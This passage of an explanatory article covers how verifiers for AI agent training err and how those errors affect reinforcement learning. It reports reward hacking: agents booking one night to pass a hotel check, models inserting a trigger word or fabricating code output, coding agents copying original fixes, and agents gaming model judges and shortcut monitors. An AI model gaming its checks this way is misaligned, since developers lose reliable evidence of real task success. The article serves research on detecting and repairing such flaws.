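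4. It searches the trace for harmful extras that nobody requested, such as a warranty added to a purchase.
5. It gives a process score, which is the share of the available points that the agent earned, and a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

Several of these stages correct faults that the team found in earlier rubrics. Models added requirements that the user never stated. Some criteria overlapped, so the agent lost points several times for one mistake. Others applied only under certain conditions, such as when a user wants organic blueberries but will accept ordinary ones if the shop has run out. The verifier now leaves out criteria whose conditions don't arise. The team informally estimates that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with human labels.

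The judge from WebVoyager, an earlier project on web agents, is simpler and has no rubric. One model reads the agent's final answer and the most recent screenshots, up to 30. In the hotel booking, those would include the payment page at step 31 but not the listing at step 9.

### How often the verifiers are wrong

Rosset's team compared several verifiers with expert labels on an internal set of 140 traces. A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs it passes, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful runs it fails. WebJudge, another existing judge, selects screenshots but has no rubric.

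| Verifier | Underlying model | FPR | FNR | 1 − FPR − FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. WebVoyager's judge passed nearly half of the failures, partly because it used an older model. With GPT-5.2, it passed far fewer failures but also rejected more successes.

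The published rates imply that only about 60 of the 140 traces were failures, and the verifier passed at most one of them. With so few failures, its true false positive rate could be several times the reported 0.01. The team also compared versions of the verifier on these traces during development, which tends to make the final version look more accurate than it is. On the 106 traces that outside annotators labelled, its false positive rate was 0.08 and its false negative rate was 0.31.

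### How random mistakes weaken the signal

The last column of the table shows how much of a real improvement survives the verifier's mistakes. If s is the true success rate, the verifier passes a share 1 − FNR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures:

measured success rate = s × (1 − FNR) + (1 − s) × FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × s

Suppose training raises the hotel agent's true success rate from 25% to 45%, a gain of 20 points. The rate measured by the Universal Verifier rises from 17.8% to 31.2%, a gain of 13.4 points, or 67% of the true gain. The rate measured by WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o rises from 52.8% to 59.0%, a gain of 6.2 points, or 31% of the true gain.

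*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calls this factor J and shows that it also determines how strongly GRPO reinforces good runs over bad ones. The average difference in advantage between a successful and a failed run is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At a true success rate of 25%, this difference is 2.31 with a perfect verifier (the gap between the +1.73 and −0.58 calculated earlier), 1.75 with the Universal Verifier and 0.62 with WebVoyager's judge. A developer would need about 1.7 times as many traces with the Universal Verifier, and about 14 times as many with WebVoyager's judge, to detect the effect of a single step as reliably as with perfect labels.

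In Rad and colleagues' model, random verifier errors change how fast the agent learns but not its final performance, as long as J is above zero. At zero the agent learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. When they deliberately corrupted the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose or fell as they had predicted.

In other experiments, training was less tolerant of verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these errors. In one, a model scored 72% on a maths benchmark after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A different model collapsed when they reversed only 30%. With a limited training budget, even random errors can lower the final result, and false positives did somewhat more damage than false negatives at the same J.

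Under the simple error model used earlier, a single human rater in CUAVerifierBench is wrong 11.5% of the time in either direction, so their J is 0.77. One GDPval expert has a J of about 0.65. The Universal Verifier's J of 0.67 is in the same range, though the tasks differ. Its J also depends on whose labels count as correct. It is only 0.33 against the verdicts that outside annotators gave before seeing the verifier's reasons, and 0.61 against their revised verdicts.

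A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction that makes the reward right on average:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

The correction turns a pass from WebVoyager's judge into a reward of +1.77 and a fail into −1.45. On average, successful runs then get the correct reward of 1 and failed runs get 0, but individual rewards vary much more. The correction has to be applied after GRPO rescales the rewards, because the rescaling would otherwise cancel it. It also assumes that the verifier's mistakes don't depend on how the agent behaves.

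### When the agent learns the verifier's mistakes

During training, that assumption often fails. Suppose the hotel script checks that a reservation exists and costs at most 300 dollars, but doesn't check the number of nights. At first the agent fails in 75% of runs, including 3% in which it books one night by mistake and pays 180 dollars. The script passes that 3%, so its false positive rate is 3/75, or 4%. If the script makes no other mistakes, J is 0.96, which looks excellent.

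But GRPO rewards a one-night booking as much as a correct one, and one night is easier to fit within the budget. The agent may learn to book just one night increasingly often. If it does so every time, the script passes every run, the true success rate is zero, and the false positive rate is 100%. Exploiting a flaw in the reward to score highly without doing the task is called reward hacking.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models with a checker that was accurate except for one deliberate flaw. Without the flaw, both models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct.

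When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned full marks, and the models stopped improving. Another version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound, and their accuracy levelled off below its normal maximum. When the trigger was "python", they wrote imitation code and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report that in one case accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.

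These results depended on how often a model already showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour usually went with correct work. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict them. When the team accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the initial false positive rate fell, but the models ended up worse, perhaps because they learned to guess too high or too low.

False negatives were less dangerous than false positives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. This supports the design of the Universal Verifier, which rejects many good runs to pass very few bad ones. But even a 1% false positive rate can grow if the agent learns to produce runs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

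Sums are much simpler than agent tasks, and the researchers planted the flaws themselves, but there is similar evidence from coding agents. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained agents to fix software faults, with test results as the reward. They removed known leaks in advance, such as later versions of the code, but some agents still looked for the original fix instead of working one out. Runs that retrieved material from the original solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

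The team then added a monitor that reads the whole trace and penalises such shortcuts. The table gives averages for three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent trained without the monitor scores higher on tests alone, but about 20 points lower than the monitored agent once shortcuts are discounted. This comparison may overstate the monitored agent's performance, because the same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts in training and to detect them here, and the agent could have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. The team regularly reviewed new traces and updated the monitor for this reason.

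Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, repaired the tests during training instead. When their system detected an exploit, it left the reward for that run unchanged so that the agent had no incentive to hide the exploit. It then fixed the flaw, confirmed that the new version blocked the exploit and still accepted valid solutions, and used that version for later runs. Across 20 experiments, this cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of unseen problems that the agent solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%.

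Model judges can be exploited too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an agent learned that its judge approved responses beginning with a certain phrase, and 94% of its outputs became that phrase alone. The Qwen team found that agents building web pages wrote longer and longer code to get higher scores from judges given only the code and screenshots. This stopped when the judge scored recordings of the page in use.

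Human ratings don't prevent reward hacking either, because an agent can exploit the mistakes of a reward model trained on them. The Qwen team gives this as a reason for not training a reward model on user feedback. However, a person who reads a new trace can notice a new trick that a fixed script would keep rewarding.

### What audits of coding tests found

Tests can also be wrong even when no agent exploits them. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

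In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One problem described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

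The auditors chose the 138 problems because they were hard for o3, so the sample is not random. They found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the problems they did not audit may include more. If a developer trained an agent on problems like these, the tests would penalise good work and could reward the agent for having memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered nearly impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information about a later version of the software.

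OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew that advice after another audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. People looked only at the flagged tasks, so they would have missed faults in the others.

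Some of these tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the reviewing agents named it in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

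Training data has similar faults. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 traces from a dataset used to train a coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the agent's code passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the problem described.

### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

Even sound tests check only part of what a user wants. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update*. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use. The four that passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, mostly because they lacked proper tests or documentation. The original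 developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a larger follow-up in which four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that, METR found that the share of AI solutions that maintainers would accept was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions.

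The maintainers' reasons for rejecting solutions included poor style, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem. Whether a rejected solution counts as a false positive depends on the developer's goal, which tests can't determine. A badly written but correct fix is a success if she wants working code, but not if she wants code that a project will accept.

The comparison is limited because the agents couldn't respond to feedback, as human developers usually can, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The maintainers were also an imperfect standard, since they rejected about a third of the human solutions. METR found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a solution that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI found many more such cases, but among problems that its model had struggled with.

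### What it costs to build and check a verifier

Verifiers still depend on human labels, as critics of automated rewards point out, because developers use those labels to test them. But testing takes far fewer labels than training. Rosset and colleagues used 140 internal traces and 106 external ones, compared with the 512,000 traces in the training run costed earlier. Test sets this small can't show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 failed traces with no false passes among them. At half an hour each, those 300 traces would take 150 hours to label, compared with 256,000 hours for the training run.

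Building the verifier takes expert time as well. The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions for models, which one expert refined over three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset's team also gave the job to an AI agent, which reached about 70% of the expert's result in roughly a day. The agent made small, cautious changes and missed the larger design ideas, but it found further improvements when it started from the expert's finished version. The verifier works for many web tasks, so a developer has to do this work only once.

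Test suites and end-state checks need new work for every task. To produce SWE-bench Verified, engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500. That took about 5,100 reviews, or ten for every problem kept, and the later audit still found faults in at least 82 of the 500. The audit of SWE-bench Pro took another 1,430 engineer reviews.

How much expert time a verifier saves depends on how often the agent attempts each task. Suppose an expert needs five hours to prepare a task and its checks, within the three to eight hours reported for MKA. If the training run uses 1,000 tasks and the agent attempts each one 512 times, preparation takes 5,000 hours, or about 35 seconds of expert time per trace. If every update instead uses 64 new tasks, the run needs 32,000 tasks and 160,000 hours of preparation, more than half the time it would take to rate every trace by hand.

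Automation can reduce this cost. The Qwen team builds coding tasks from past changes to public software, using the original developers' tests. This produces many tasks cheaply, but some have vague requests or tests that check something other than what was requested. The team therefore uses a model to screen the tasks, and compared its verdicts with human labels. The model was better at recognising clear requests (an F1 of about 91%) than at judging whether the tests matched them (81%).

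### Tasks without a checkable end state

Some tasks have nothing definite to check, such as the earlier request for "somewhere reasonable" or a web page that should look good. For these, the developer needs a model judge, a person, or both.

The Qwen team tested rubric-based judges on 671 web-design tasks, with about 26 criteria per task. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 (1 would be an identical order). But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two models' work. Ties may partly explain the low agreement. A judge that only slightly favors the better model can still produce a reliable ranking over hundreds of tasks, even when many single verdicts are wrong. Training depends on single verdicts, so a judge that ranks models well may still give a noisy reward.

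A better judge also can't fix a rubric that has the wrong criteria. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical answers in which researchers trained a model with a strong judge and a rubric. Other judges, who compared answers without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers on 78% of questions. The trained model had learned to meet the criteria, but its answers had become worse overall.

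Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, found audits of verifiers for long agent tasks but no study of how the verifiers' errors affect training. The experiments by the Qwen team and by Lu and colleagues begin to address this question for software, where tests are available. There is less evidence for tasks such as planning a trip.

### The work that remains for people

Automated verifiers change the work people do more than they reduce the need for it. People still have to decide what the rubric should reward and whether a $310 hotel with free breakfast is a failure. They also have to keep checking the verifier while the agent trains, because its error rates at the start poorly predict later ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the beginning and end of training.

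A regular audit of passed runs is affordable. If people read 100 of them after every 50 updates, they read 1,000 during training, which takes about 500 hours and costs roughly $12,700 at TRAIL's price. If 3% of passes are false, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But if readers overlook 60% of false passes, as in the earlier example of the hidden overcharge, the chance of catching one falls to 70%. Reading some failed runs as well would show whether the verifier is rejecting good work.

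Using human verdicts as an occasional reward would take much more human labor than using what people find in an audit to repair the verifier. Egashira and colleagues found that replacing the flawed checker with an accurate one at every tenth update was enough to get a stalled model improving again. Where the flaw had caused a collapse, they needed the accurate checker at every second update. In the costed training run, human labels would take 25,600 hours at every tenth update and 128,000 at every second update.

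A developer can also run two different verifiers, such as a test suite and a model judge, and have people focus on the traces where the two disagree. OpenAI's auditors similarly referred disagreements between engineers for further investigation. As with the flagged traces in Counsel, the developer should add some randomly chosen traces to find mistakes that both verifiers miss.

Repairs to the verifier need checking too. When the hotel agent starts booking single nights, it is easy to make the script check the number of nights as well, but tests for software are harder to repair. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 61.9% of the new tests that a model wrote to block bad solutions also rejected the correct one. Running each new test on a solution already known to be right catches this mistake before the test is used to score the agent.
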